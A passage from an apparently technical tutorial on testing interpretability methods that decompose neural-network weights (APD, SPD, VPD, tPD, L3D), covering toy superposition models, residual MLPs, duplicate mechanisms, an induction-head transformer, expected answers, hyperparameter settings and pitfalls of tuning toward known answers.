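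The mistake about the task matters more for the output matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues supported their answer with a theory of computation in superposition, but this network probably doesn't compute in superposition. The counting argument still holds because it depends only on the numbers of features and neurons.

The network is still useful for checking code. Vigouroux and Sharkey used it in July 2026 to check that tPD returned three parts for three chosen features, and this test works whatever the neurons do with those features.

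### Training on the fourth power of the error

Also in July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a version of the network that does seem to compute in superposition. They removed the residual connection, so the target is ReLU(x), and trained on the average fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss) instead of its square (L² loss). Removing the connection isn't enough by itself, since with L² loss their network still learned half the features and ignored the others.

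The rank limit explains why the loss matters. The network could ignore half the features, leaving an error of 1 on each ignored feature when it is active. It could instead produce every feature at half strength, with an error of 0.5 on the feature itself and leaks of about 0.05 on each of the other 99 outputs. Both solutions have an average squared error of 0.5 per feature, so L² loss doesn't favor sharing neurons between features. The average fourth-power error is 0.5 for ignoring half the features but only about 0.06 for sharing, because raising small leaks to the fourth power makes them negligible.

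The trained network produces each feature at about 81% of its proper strength. Higher strength would reduce the error on active features but increase the leaks.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first measured how evenly the network's error is spread across its features. They calculated each feature's mean squared error and divided the standard deviation of these 100 errors by their mean. With L² loss the ratio was 0.999; it would be 1 if half the errors were zero and the other half were equal to each other. With the five larger exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8, the ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046.

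Treating all 100 features evenly is weak evidence on its own, because a network that ignored them all would do the same. The size of the loss is more convincing, since the naive solution's L⁴ loss is about 28 times the trained network's, and still about 26 times after a constant is added to the ignored outputs.

They then worked out how the network does it. Each feature has strong weights, of about 0.34, to a small set of neurons, which they call its codeword, and weights of about −0.02 to all other neurons. Codewords contain five to seven neurons and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so the features are spread almost evenly across the neurons. When a feature is positive, its codeword neurons fire and the negative weights keep the others from firing.

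To check that the network identifies features by their codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a swap test. They moved the activations that one feature produces on its codeword neurons to another feature's codeword neurons. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. This suggests that the network identifies a feature by which neurons fire, and that their exact values hardly matter.

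The output matrix is almost a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, meaning the matrix that comes closest to undoing it. This allows a very short description of the network. Given the codewords, three numbers are enough:

- a, the weight from a feature to the neurons in its codeword
- b, its weight to all other neurons
- c, the factor that scales the pseudoinverse

A network built from these three numbers has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The exact choice of codewords isn't important either. Artificial codewords of five neurons gave 1.12 times the trained loss, provided that every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords and the codewords overlapped as little as possible. Without the step that reduces overlaps, codes of this length gave 1.67 to 1.90 times the trained loss.

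The remaining gap arises because training adjusts the individual weights more finely than two values allow. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't know what explains the rest.

Other work supports the contrast between the two losses. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and measured how much the features leak into each other under the best possible linear readout. Leakage was 1.0002 times the theoretical minimum after L⁴ training and between 19 and 32 times after L² training. But they warn that a random arrangement of features also comes within 0.05% of the minimum, so low leakage doesn't show that a network has learned anything. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), Gibson trained a network to identify which inputs are active, and it also developed sparse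 binary codes.

### The expected answer for the repaired network

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test decomposition methods on their network, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published such a test. They have also worked out how the network operates, but have not said which parts a method should return.

The input matrix should again decompose into 100 parts, one per feature. Testers now also know that each part should have five to seven large weights to known neurons. They should use the version with the 1,000-dimensional embedding, which has the same codes, so that the parts aren't simply columns of the matrix.

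Testers could still disagree about the output matrix. If it counts as one mechanism, every input with an active feature needs a component of rank 50. But when a single feature is positive, only its five to seven codeword neurons fire, so a split by neuron needs only five to seven rank-one parts and reproduces the output exactly. A split by feature needs one part but has the leakage calculated earlier. SPD's importance penalty should favor the split by neuron over the single block. Testers could write down this prediction before running SPD, which nobody did for the original output matrix. If SPD returned a single block here, its answer for the original network would be in doubt too.

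A narrower embedding would also answer the objection that the features barely interfere. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained one version with a 50-dimensional embedding, so the directions of its 100 features can't be independent. The network still treated the features fairly evenly, with a score of 0.20, but they didn't check whether it used the same codes. It isn't clear what a decomposition method should return for this network's input matrix. In the LessWrong discussion, Bushnaq and colleagues considered a language model that recognizes more word pairs than its residual stream has dimensions, and initially thought SPD should find one part per pair. The counting argument applies there too, so those parts would have to leak.

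### When functions outnumber parts

Hänni and colleagues introduced a different test of computation in superposition, the Universal-AND problem, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The network receives m inputs that are each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1, and must compute for every pair whether both are 1. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs. In their solution, each neuron connects to only a small random selection of the inputs.

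Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on this problem with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons followed by a linear readout. The network learned a dense solution, in which every neuron reads every input and contributes to every output. Each neuron's input weights take one of two values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others, with no apparent pattern in which inputs get which value.

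For any two inputs, this sorts the neurons into four groups. Neurons in group A have a weight of 0.1 for both inputs, those in group C have −0.25 for both, and those in B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs at 0, the groups respond as follows:

| Group | Neither input is 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
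| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Readout: four times (A and C minus both B groups) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Newgas estimates that this dense solution has less noise than the sparse design when few inputs are active. With about ten or more active inputs, training starts to find worse solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

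The loss function matters here too. Pairs with both inputs at 0 are far more common than the others, so Newgas weighted the loss to give the three cases (both 0, one of each, both 1) equal influence. Theoretical results also depend on what counts as an error. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a vector must be to store m features so that separate threshold units can read every pairwise AND from it. If k features are active and k is very small compared with m, the required width ranges from 2 to 16 times k log m. The lowest width applies when it is enough that all outputs are probably right and the units can use the best threshold. The highest applies when the expected number of errors must vanish and the threshold is fixed halfway between the values for one and two active inputs.

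Sharing also has limits. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems including pairwise logic, the number of neurons needed to compute n outputs grows at least as fast as √(n log n). This bound still allows far fewer neurons than functions.

Newgas suggests using the network to test tools that look for circuits. Its first weight matrix has 100 columns, one per input, so parameter decomposition should split the matrix into 100 parts, even though the network computes 4,950 ANDs, one for each pair of inputs. No pair has its own weights in that matrix. The pairs become separate only in the readout, and because they outnumber the neurons, no set of parts can separate them there without leakage. A method could therefore decompose the network correctly without returning any part that corresponds to a single AND.

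Newgas also froze the first matrix at random values and trained only the readout, which still learned a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. A decomposition of the first matrix would give 100 parts whether its weights were trained or random, so it has the same weakness as the residual MLP's input matrix.

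## Running the whole test and reading its failures

Bhagat and colleagues found the flaw in the residual MLP's task only after Braun and colleagues had decomposed the network with APD. Testers can catch such flaws earlier by checking the target model first. They then write down the expected answer, choose how many parts the method may use, and train the parts and their importance functions together. Finally, they inspect and score the result, then repeat the run with other random seeds.

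### Before the decomposition

Training the target network takes little time. To test SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained each toy model of superposition for 10,000 steps, with batches of 1,024 inputs for TMS 5-2 and 8,192 for TMS 40-10. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that the network has the structure the tester expects. Braun and colleagues found TMS 5-2 somewhat brittle even to train, so its five columns are worth plotting. If training has left one feature out, the correct decomposition has four parts, and a method that returned four would seem to have failed. For the residual MLP, the tester should also retrain on a noise-free target, since the loss alone misled people about that network.

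The expected answer should cover every matrix and state which differences don't matter. For TMS 5-2 with an identity matrix, it would list five parts of W, each equal to one column and important only when its feature is active. It would also list two parts of the identity matrix that are important together, and note that only their sum matters. If the tester has no firm expectation for a matrix, such as the residual MLP's output matrix, writing that down helps them avoid counting any result as a pass.

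The next choice is the number of slots, which should exceed the expected number of parts because a method can't return more parts than it has slots. APD also needs spare slots for components that "die" (fall out of use) during training. Braun and colleagues gave it 50 slots for the 40 features of TMS 40-10.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend doing an exploratory run with too many slots, then ranking the subcomponents by the logarithm of their average importance and looking for a sharp drop between those in use and the dead ones. They found that training works best when there are at most about twice as many slots as subcomponents in use. Most of the SPD toy runs had four or five times as many slots as expected parts in W or the input matrices, and still returned the right number of parts.

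### The published settings

These are the settings Bushnaq and colleagues published for SPD, but the number of slots for TMS 40-10 comes from Goodfire's log of the runs. β₃ is the weight of the importance penalty, and p is the power to which the penalty raises each importance.

| Network | Steps | Batch size | Learning rate | Slots per matrix | β₃ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMS 5-2 | 40,000 | 4,096 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.003 | 1 |
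| TMS 40-10 | 40,000 | 4,096 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| Residual MLP, one layer | 30,000 | 2,048 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.00001 | 2 |
| Residual MLP, two layers | 50,000 | 2,048 | 0.001 | 400 | 0.00001 | 2 |
| Residual MLP, three layers | 200,000 | 2,048 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.000005 | 2 |

The other losses have a weight of 1 throughout. Each importance function has 16 hidden neurons, except in the three-layer network, where it has 128. Every run uses the same feature sparsity as the target's training.

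β₃ falls by a factor of 600 from the top of the table to the bottom, probably partly because the mean squared error averages over all outputs, while the importance penalty is a sum. An error of 0.5 on a single output adds 0.05 to the loss of a network with five outputs, but 0.0025 if there are 100. With the same β₃, the penalty would therefore be much larger relative to the mean squared error in the larger network.

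We can estimate how small β₃ has to be. Suppose that removing a necessary subcomponent completely would raise the reconstruction losses by E, and that the output error is proportional to the share removed. If the subcomponent has importance g, random masks cause an average loss of E × (1 − g)² / 3. With p = 2, training therefore minimizes

E × (1 − g)² / 3 + β₃ × g²

which is lowest at

g = E / (E + 3β₃)

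In the one-layer residual MLP, a feature with a value of 0.75 gets about 0.45 of its output from the neurons. Removing its part of the input matrix would raise the two reconstruction losses by a total of about 0.003. The formula gives an importance of 0.99 with the published β₃, and would give 0.5 if β₃ were 100 times larger.

For a feature with a value of 0.1, even the published β₃ gives an importance of only about 0.64, because losing such a small output adds little error. A low importance therefore doesn't by itself indicate a fault. Testers can judge the penalty better from strongly active features, and a feature value of 0.75 is sensible for the standard plots.

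### Symptoms and remedies

The plot of importances for inputs with one active feature is usually the first thing to check after training. The table below lists faults that show up in this plot or in the losses.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several parts of an input matrix are important for one feature | Importance penalty too weak | Raise β₃ |
| Importances are far below 1 even for strong features, and reconstruction losses are high | Importance penalty too strong | Lower β₃ |
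| A high-rank part breaks up into roughly one piece per feature | Importance penalty too strong | Lower β₃ until the losses recover |
| The unmasked parts together don't reproduce the target's output | Faithfulness loss too weak | Raise its weight, by a factor of 10 at a time |
| Some parts never activate | Spare slots, or components that died in training | Ignore them if the expected parts are all there; otherwise add slots |
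| APD components each handle two features | Quota k too low | Raise k, or limit components to rank one |
| APD spreads one feature over several components | Quota k too high | Lower k, or limit components to rank one |
| An importance stays at 0 or 1 on every input and doesn't respond to training | Flat ends of the hard sigmoid | Give the flat ends a slight slope (a leaky sigmoid) |
| Deeper residual MLPs give different results with different seeds | Possibly unlucky starting values | Repeat the run and report every result; no established cure |

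The right quota for APD also depends on the batch size. Braun and colleagues chose k = 1.28 for the residual MLPs so that almost no batch would have more active features than the quota allowed. Their paper gives the batch size as 256 in one appendix and 2,048 in another. A batch of 256 inputs has 256 active features on average, with a standard deviation of 16. The quota allows 328 components, which is 4.5 standard deviations above that average.

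With 2,048 inputs, k = 1.10 would give the same margin, because random variation is relatively smaller in a larger batch. If the larger figure is correct, k = 1.28 allowed an average batch about 570 more components than it had active features. This excess would explain much of the spreading that Braun and colleagues saw.

The APD experiment on TMS 40-10 set k to 1, although the network's inputs have two active features on average. Weakly active features may not need a component, but k still looks low enough to favor components that each handle two features. APD's direction score of 0.996 on this network can't rule that out.

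The APD and SPD papers differ on how much k matters. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues report that the loss weights had the most influence on the results and k had somewhat less, while the learning rate schedule, number of steps and batch size made little difference. In the later SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on APD, describe APD as extremely sensitive to k and say that β₃ can be set much less precisely.

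### Repeating the run

SPD's results varied with the seed on the two-layer and three-layer residual MLPs, but not on the toy models of superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that unfavorable starting values caused the variation, but they don't report how many runs failed. The published runs therefore show that SPD can decompose these networks, but not how reliably it does so.

A few repeat runs can't rule out a high failure rate either. If five runs in a row succeed, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is still 45%. After ten successes in a row, it is 26%.

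Testers also need to vary the seed for the target model's starting weights separately from the seed for the decomposition's. If both change at once, either could cause a different result. The simplest approach is to decompose one target several times with different seeds, then train new targets and recompute the expected answer for each. A new TMS 5-2 will usually have its pentagon rotated or its features in a different order, so the old model's columns no longer apply.

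### Checks with and without an expected answer

Some checks work on any network. With every mask set to 1, the parts together should perform as well as the target. On most inputs, at least some parts should have an importance of 1, and Bushnaq and colleagues take the absence of such values as a sign that β₃ is too high. Testers can also check whether separate runs agree and whether the output stays accurate under masks chosen to do the most damage.

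A tester can compare the reconstruction loss with the error that interference should cause, but this check is only partly independent of the expected answer because it requires knowing roughly how features interfere. For TMS 5-2, the earlier estimates of this error were between 0.00001 and 0.00015. A loss far above that range suggests that a necessary part is missing. If the loss is well below it, the run is probably keeping extra parts, because the expected decomposition can't reach a loss that low.

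Other checks make sense only when there is an expected answer. They test whether the number of parts is right, whether the parts match the columns, and whether each part of an input matrix serves one feature.

A decomposition can pass most of these checks and still be wrong. Take a network that copies two features to two outputs, so that its weight matrix is [1 0; 0 1]. The expected parts are [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1]. Suppose a method returns four rank-one parts instead:

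- A = [1 1; 0 0]
- B = [0 0; 1 1]
- C = [0 −1; 0 0]
- D = [0 0; −1 0]

Suppose also that only A is important when the first feature is active alone, only B when the second is, and all four when both are. For the input (1, 0), the checks give these results:

| Check | Result | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all parts | [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| Output with only the important part | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
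| Number of important parts | 1 | 1 |
| Direction and length scores | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1.000 and 1.000 |
| Mean squared error with random masks | 0.083 | 0 |
| Mean squared error with the worst masks | 0.5 | 0 |

The fault is that B and D both act on the first feature and cancel each other. If a mask keeps B and removes D, the output becomes (1, 1), and the error is as large as if the whole matrix were missing. Only the masked runs reveal this, although a tester who plotted all four parts would also notice two extra parts.

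SPD couldn't produce these importances because part A's importance function receives only the sum of the two features. That sum is the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the function must return the same importance for both. VPD's importance function receives all the activations and could distinguish the two inputs, so demanding masks are more necessary for VPD.

For the same reason, Bushnaq and colleagues don't train VPD on the error that results from using the importances themselves as masks. They write that a decomposition could easily get this error close to zero without capturing any more of the network's computation. They measure it after training, and it is informative because training didn't optimize it.

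A correct decomposition can also fail a reasonable check. For language models, the VPD paper advises that an input should need far fewer subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, since otherwise the decomposition hasn't simplified much. The identity matrix in TMS 5-2 fails this check because it has rank two and needs both of its subcomponents whenever a feature is active. The correct 50-part decomposition of the residual MLP's output matrix would fail it too.

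### Toy models as software tests

Bushnaq and colleagues released a code library with SPD that reproduces the toy experiments, and another with VPD that reproduces the work on language models. Anyone who changes the code can compare their results with Goodfire's online log of the SPD runs, which is sorted by toy model. Others have used the toy models and the language model side by side. One experiment in Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* covers both the published residual MLPs and the language model with 67 million parameters.

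A regression test reruns a known case after each change to a program and compares the result with the old one. Suppose a programmer accidentally fixes SPD's random numbers at 1. Every mask is then 1 whatever the importances are, so the reconstruction losses fall to zero as soon as the parts sum to the target's weights, while the penalty pushes every importance to 0. The total loss is then lower than in any correct run, and someone who watched only the loss would think the change had improved the method. But on TMS 5-2, the importance plot would be blank where it should show five high values.

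Different networks expose different mistakes. TMS 5-2 is the natural first test because its answer is undisputed and doesn't depend on the seed. The version with an identity matrix also shows whether a change makes the method split a single linear map into too many parts. A two-layer residual MLP can expose errors in how the code passes activations between layers, but it makes a poor automatic test because the programmer can't tell a bug from an unlucky seed without repeating a failed run many times.

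A program can check some properties in one training step, without a full run. Every mask should lie between its importance and 1, and in VPD the parts and the remainder should sum exactly to the original weights. The full run is for faults that appear only when all the losses act together.

Even a thorough set of toy tests would miss some serious faults. Random masks alone were enough on many toy models, so a programmer could accidentally switch off VPD's search for harmful masks and still get the right answer on the standard models. To catch this mistake, the tests would need to include a network with parts that cancel each other, or a separate check that the search still finds masks with a large error.

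### Tuning toward the known answer

The settings table has a different β₃ for almost every network, and the number of slots, the learning rate and the length of training also vary. A researcher who knows the correct answer can keep adjusting these settings until the method returns it. The final run then shows that some settings work, which is much weaker evidence than a success with settings chosen without looking at the answer.

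The choice can change the conclusion as well as the quality of the result. Raising β₃ brought SPD's result on the residual MLP's output matrix close to APD's, and a researcher who trusted APD could have mistaken this for a success. They would have recognized the high reconstruction losses as a warning only if they had decided beforehand how much loss was acceptable.

A commenter on the LessWrong page of Bushnaq and colleagues argued that, for a single linear map, SPD can find only the exact set of input directions or the whole map. If each matrix has only these two possible answers, finding the expected one is less impressive than a count of 100 correct parts suggests. Badly set penalties do produce other outcomes, but these have faults such as many redundant parts or high losses, so the objection has some merit for well-tuned runs.

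Selecting runs has a similar effect to tuning settings. Braun and colleagues also tested APD on a network whose weights they had set by hand to compute four separate functions. Small changes in the settings led to very different results, and they call the run they show "cherry-picked" from many. Even in that run, some weights ended up in the wrong component. The example suggests that APD can roughly separate the four functions, but it doesn't show how often it would do so for someone who didn't know what to look for.

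Tuning toward a known answer can be a legitimate way to calibrate a method, as long as nobody counts the known mechanisms as discoveries. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend it for choosing settings when only some of a network's mechanisms are known, including any that researchers planted there themselves. It assumes that the settings that suit the known mechanisms also suit the unknown ones, which is doubtful if the known and unknown mechanisms differ a lot in size or in how often the network uses them.

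A more convincing toy test would separate tuning from scoring. The researcher could tune SPD on the one-layer residual MLP, then decompose a newly trained network with the same settings and score it once. For a network of a different size, they could fix a rule for β₃ in advance, such as scaling it with the number of outputs. Publishing the whole range of settings that give the right answer would also help. A method that works over a tenfold range of β₃ is much more useful on a language model than one that works only at a single value, even if their best scores are equal.

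Mayner took this kind of precaution when testing how to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms. Mayner kept the released losses and training recipes fixed and changed only the similarity measure used for grouping. Before seeing the results, Mayner predicted that a measure based on how the output responds to small changes in the weights would match the known mechanisms better than a measure based on which subcomponents are important together. On the residual MLPs, the favored measure did worse. Without a recorded prediction, Mayner could have kept adjusting that measure until it did better.

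## Toy networks for what the standard ones leave out

The toy models of superposition and the residual MLPs lack much of what makes language models hard to decompose. They have no attention or duplicate mechanisms. Their features occur independently, most of their mechanisms have rank one, and researchers usually decompose them on the same kind of data they were trained on. Researchers have built or adapted other small networks to fill most of these gaps. For correlated features, the most detailed evidence comes from tests of sparse autoencoders.

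### Decomposing a network on narrow data

Vigouroux and Sharkey tried to recover only the mechanisms behind certain inputs by running SPD on just those inputs. They used TMS 5-2 with an identity matrix and inputs in which only feature 2 was active. The recovered part of the first matrix, W, had the right weights for feature 2 but arbitrary weights for the other four features.

This happens because the network multiplies the other four columns of W by zero on these inputs, so their values can't change the output. The expected part has the reading direction (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), but a part with the same writing direction and the reading direction (0.8, 1, 0, 0, 0) does equally well. The faithfulness loss doesn't rule out the second part, because unused subcomponents can make up the difference in the sum. Vigouroux and Sharkey found many unused subcomponents with nonzero weights for every feature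 except feature 2.

The stray 0.8 distorts the outputs for other features when someone deletes the part to erase feature 2. In the idealized pentagon, if only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, deleting the part subtracts 0.8 times column 2 from the hidden vector. The output for feature 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.44, and the absent feature 5 gets an output of 0.65.

To prevent this, tPD adds a second stream of data and a catch-all part. The target stream contains the inputs the researcher wants to explain, and the non-target stream contains ordinary training data. The catch-all part is VPD's remainder, Δ, but the subcomponents no longer have to add up to W, so Δ can be as large as necessary. The masked matrix is

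W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

On target data, harmful masks can remove any amount of Δ, as in VPD, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without Δ. On non-target data, m_Δ is always 1. Both streams contribute to the importance penalty, which excludes Δ. Non-target data requires few subcomponents, so Vigouroux and Sharkey doubled the penalty there.

These rules remove the stray 0.8. When feature 1 is active in the non-target stream, the faulty part reads 0.8, and masking it distorts the output. Training could correct this by raising the part's importance, which adds to the penalty, or by reducing the 0.8 to zero and leaving the column for feature 1 in Δ, which adds nothing to the penalty. With feature 2 as the target, tPD returned one subcomponent per matrix, and those for the first and last matrices resembled the ones from a decomposition on all the data.

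For the identity matrix, however, tPD returned only one subcomponent, which maps the hidden vector of feature 2 to itself. A full decomposition returns two, which sum to the identity. The target data require only one because every vector that reaches the identity matrix is a multiple of column 2. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted features 1, 2 and 3, tPD recovered the whole identity. Two of these features would have been enough, because their columns point in different directions and no rank-one matrix can return two different directions unchanged.

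The expected answer for a targeted run therefore depends on the target data as well as the network. The second stream can't fully isolate the recovered piece in this case either. In two dimensions, a reading direction misses only the vectors perpendicular to it, so a piece that reads column 2 of a pentagon also picks up at least three of the other four features.

Narrow data can also cause a decomposition to merge mechanisms. Suppose features 1 and 2 both equal 1 in every target input. A single part that reads feature 1 and writes the sum of columns 1 and 2 then gives the right hidden vector. Δ contributes nothing on these inputs, so no choice of m_Δ reveals the merger. The importance penalty is also half that of two separate parts. If the two values varied independently, one part would not be enough. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw such mergers in a language model and advise choosing target data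 that separate the mechanisms of interest.

On the one-layer residual MLP, the targeted run on three features took about 500 steps instead of 2,500. But each tPD step processes two batches, so if the batches are equally large, the number of inputs processed falls by a factor of 2.5 rather than five. Each pass can also take less compute, because tPD needs fewer slots.

### Two copies of the same mechanism

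A network may have two mechanisms that do the same job, as large language models sometimes do. If a researcher deletes one copy of a fact, believing it is the only one, the other copy remains in the model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small transformer with this property. It receives a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and has to output the same number. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear layer that every answer must pass through. During training, they switched off each attention layer with a probability of 0.4 but always kept at least one on. Only one layer was on more than half the time, so each had to learn to copy the number by itself.

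The network's last step is a softmax, which turns the scores of the 16 possible tokens into probabilities. Suppose each attention layer raises the right answer's score by 10 and leaves the other scores at 0. With both layers on, the probability of the right answer is almost exactly 1. With one layer on, it is 0.9993, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output is 0.0007. With neither layer on, all 16 tokens are equally likely, and the divergence is 2.8.

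Keeping the second copy therefore reduces the error by less than 0.001, so with even a small importance penalty, the total loss is lower when that copy is marked as unneeded. Harmful masks don't expose the omission, because the output stays right whatever happens to the second copy while the first is in place. The omitted copy meets the decomposition's definition of an unneeded part, yet leaving it out makes the account of the network incomplete. The same could happen inside an attention layer, which also uses a softmax. Full decompositions have this problem too, but tPD moves the omitted copy into Δ, where nobody looks for separate mechanisms.

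To find hidden copies, Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted each recovered subcomponent twice, once from the full network and once from a reduced network with only the active subcomponents. If another copy is hidden among the inactive parts or in Δ, it compensates for the deletion in the full network but not in the reduced one. They flagged a subcomponent if its deletion raised the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one. In the example above, deleting the first copy raises the divergence by 0.0007 in the full network and by 2.8 in the reduced one.

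The test correctly flagged many attention subcomponents in the copying network. But it works only if the hidden copy compensates almost completely. If each layer raised the right answer's score by 4.5 instead of 10, deleting one copy from the full network would raise the divergence by about 0.14, and the test would miss the other copy. The deletion must also do measurable damage in the reduced network. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the test coarse and preliminary, and say it applies to only a small fraction of subcomponents.

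A more direct check would be to delete the recovered subcomponents from the network and decompose what remains. In the copying network this should reveal the second copy, because the output would then depend on it. Vigouroux and Sharkey don't report trying this.

### Attention and the induction head

Attention is difficult for SPD because a subcomponent's importance can depend on other positions in the text. An attention head has three weight matrices that turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys of that position and the earlier ones, and the best matches get the most attention. It then adds up the values, weighted by the attention each receives.

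In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs tested SPD on an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and a width of 16. Each input had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special marker appeared once at a random position and again at the end, and the network had to predict the token after the first marker.

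The network needs two steps for this. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker and records that it follows one. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the token with this record and copies that token's identity.

In this network, the queries and keys contain position information but the values don't, so the value matrix in the first layer receives the same vector at both markers, although only the first marker matters there. Christensen and Riggs therefore needed their attention-based importance function, which they also gave position information. At this text length, the function slowed the decomposition from about 12 steps per second to 10.

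They also added a loss that measures the output error when every mask equals its importance, with no randomness. They found that it gave a steadier signal than random masks and helped training converge. For decompositions on only a few examples, they used other losses that replace a random selection of layers at a time, but only on a language model.

The result matches the two-step circuit closely. The first four columns of numbers give the average number of active subcomponents at each position:

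| Matrix | First marker | Token after it | Final marker | Other positions | Different subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, query | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1, key | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Layer 1, value | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, query | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, key | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, value | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Christensen and Riggs also worked out how the first step finds the right position. The key subcomponent matches the marker to the position code of the next token. When they removed the position information from that token's query, the token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09. This experiment is better evidence than the table alone because it tests a specific claim about how the subcomponent works.

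The 11 subcomponents in the last row are harder to judge because the right way to split this matrix wasn't known in advance, even though the circuit was. Christensen and Riggs believe the matrix needs a rank above one because the final position has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. If the matrix were one mechanism, like the identity matrix in TMS 5-2, all 11 subcomponents should be important together, but on average only about five are. If each token had its own mechanism, there would be about 128 mechanisms, but SPD had only 100 slots.

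To test whether any method of removing rank would do as well, they compared SPD with a simple alternative based on singular value decomposition. This alternative repeatedly removes the smallest remaining piece from whichever matrix is least affected, until the output error reaches a limit. SPD matched the output with fewer pieces.

The low reconstruction error, 0.0001, is weaker evidence because Christensen and Riggs trained the decomposition to reduce exactly this error. The attention pattern also diverged from the original by 0.385 in the first layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. Much of the first-layer divergence probably comes from positions whose attention can't affect the answer, but Christensen and Riggs don't break it down by position. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody who applied SPD before VPD had measured the error under the most harmful masks, so the decomposition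 of the induction circuit is also untested under those masks. Christensen and Riggs say the correct decomposition is hard to establish even for a toy transformer.

### Circuits that share weights or have higher rank

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) came out between APD and SPD. Its method, L3D, decomposes gradients instead of weights. L3D takes an input and a reference output, which is the network's output for another randomly chosen input. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would move the network's output for the first input toward or away from the reference. This gives a gradient with one number per weight.

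If only some mechanisms are at work on an input, changes to the rest of the weights should barely affect the output, so a few directions in weight space should be enough to rebuild the gradient:

gradient ≈ Σ s_i v_i, summed over the directions with the largest |s_i|

Here v_i is a low-rank direction that L3D learns, and s_i is a score that it calculates from the gradient with a second set of learned weights. L3D keeps the top 10% of scores in each batch. Its error is the size of the difference between the true and rebuilt gradients, divided by the size of the true gradient. The directions don't have to sum to the network's weights, and their signs are arbitrary.

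Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four networks of increasing difficulty:

| Task | What it tests | Directions allowed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild 5 features from 2 dimensions | Features in superposition | 5 of rank 1 | 19% |
| Output 10 weighted sums of 10 features, from 5 dimensions | Circuits that share weights | 10 of rank 1 | 6.4% |
| Output weighted sums of 30 features that occur in groups of 5 | Circuits of higher rank | 8, with various ranks | Nearly the same for ranks 1 and 5 |
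| Square each of 5 features | Nonlinear functions over several layers | 5 of rank 2 | 32% |

In the first network, each direction matched one feature and was nearly parallel to that feature's original weights. Chrisman and colleagues relate the 19% error to interference between features that are active at once, and expect it to shrink in networks with more dimensions.

The second network, which was new, multiplies its inputs by a fixed matrix, A, whose entries Chrisman and colleagues drew at random between 0 and 3. Every output depends on every feature, so the weights that lead to one output take part in ten circuits. This is a stricter test than the toy model of superposition, where each output has to reproduce only one feature. L3D found one direction per feature. The researchers then calculated the entries of A from these directions, up to a scale factor, and their estimates accounted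 for 92% of the variation in the true values.

In the third network, the five features in each group were always active or inactive together, so the expected answer was six circuits of rank five. L3D found six and left its other two directions unused. Without spare directions, training often got stuck. Rank-one directions did nearly as well as rank-five directions, so the test confirmed the grouping but provided little evidence about rank.

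The input values probably explain part of this. They are uniform between 0 and 1, so the five active values in a group tend to be of similar size, and the single direction corresponding to their sum captures 80% of their average squared length. With values between −1 and 1, that direction would capture only 20%, and a rank-one direction could not replace the group so easily. Inputs in that range would be a better test of higher-rank circuits.

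The fourth network has four hidden layers and uses a smooth relative of the ReLU. L3D again found one direction per feature, but with a larger error, which Chrisman and colleagues blame mostly on the 10% quota. With five directions, the quota allows an average of only half a direction per input. That would be enough for the active features alone, which average 0.25 per input, but inputs with no active features can also have a gradient, because their outputs differ from the reference, and this uses up some of the quota. The error was lower with 10 or 15 directions.

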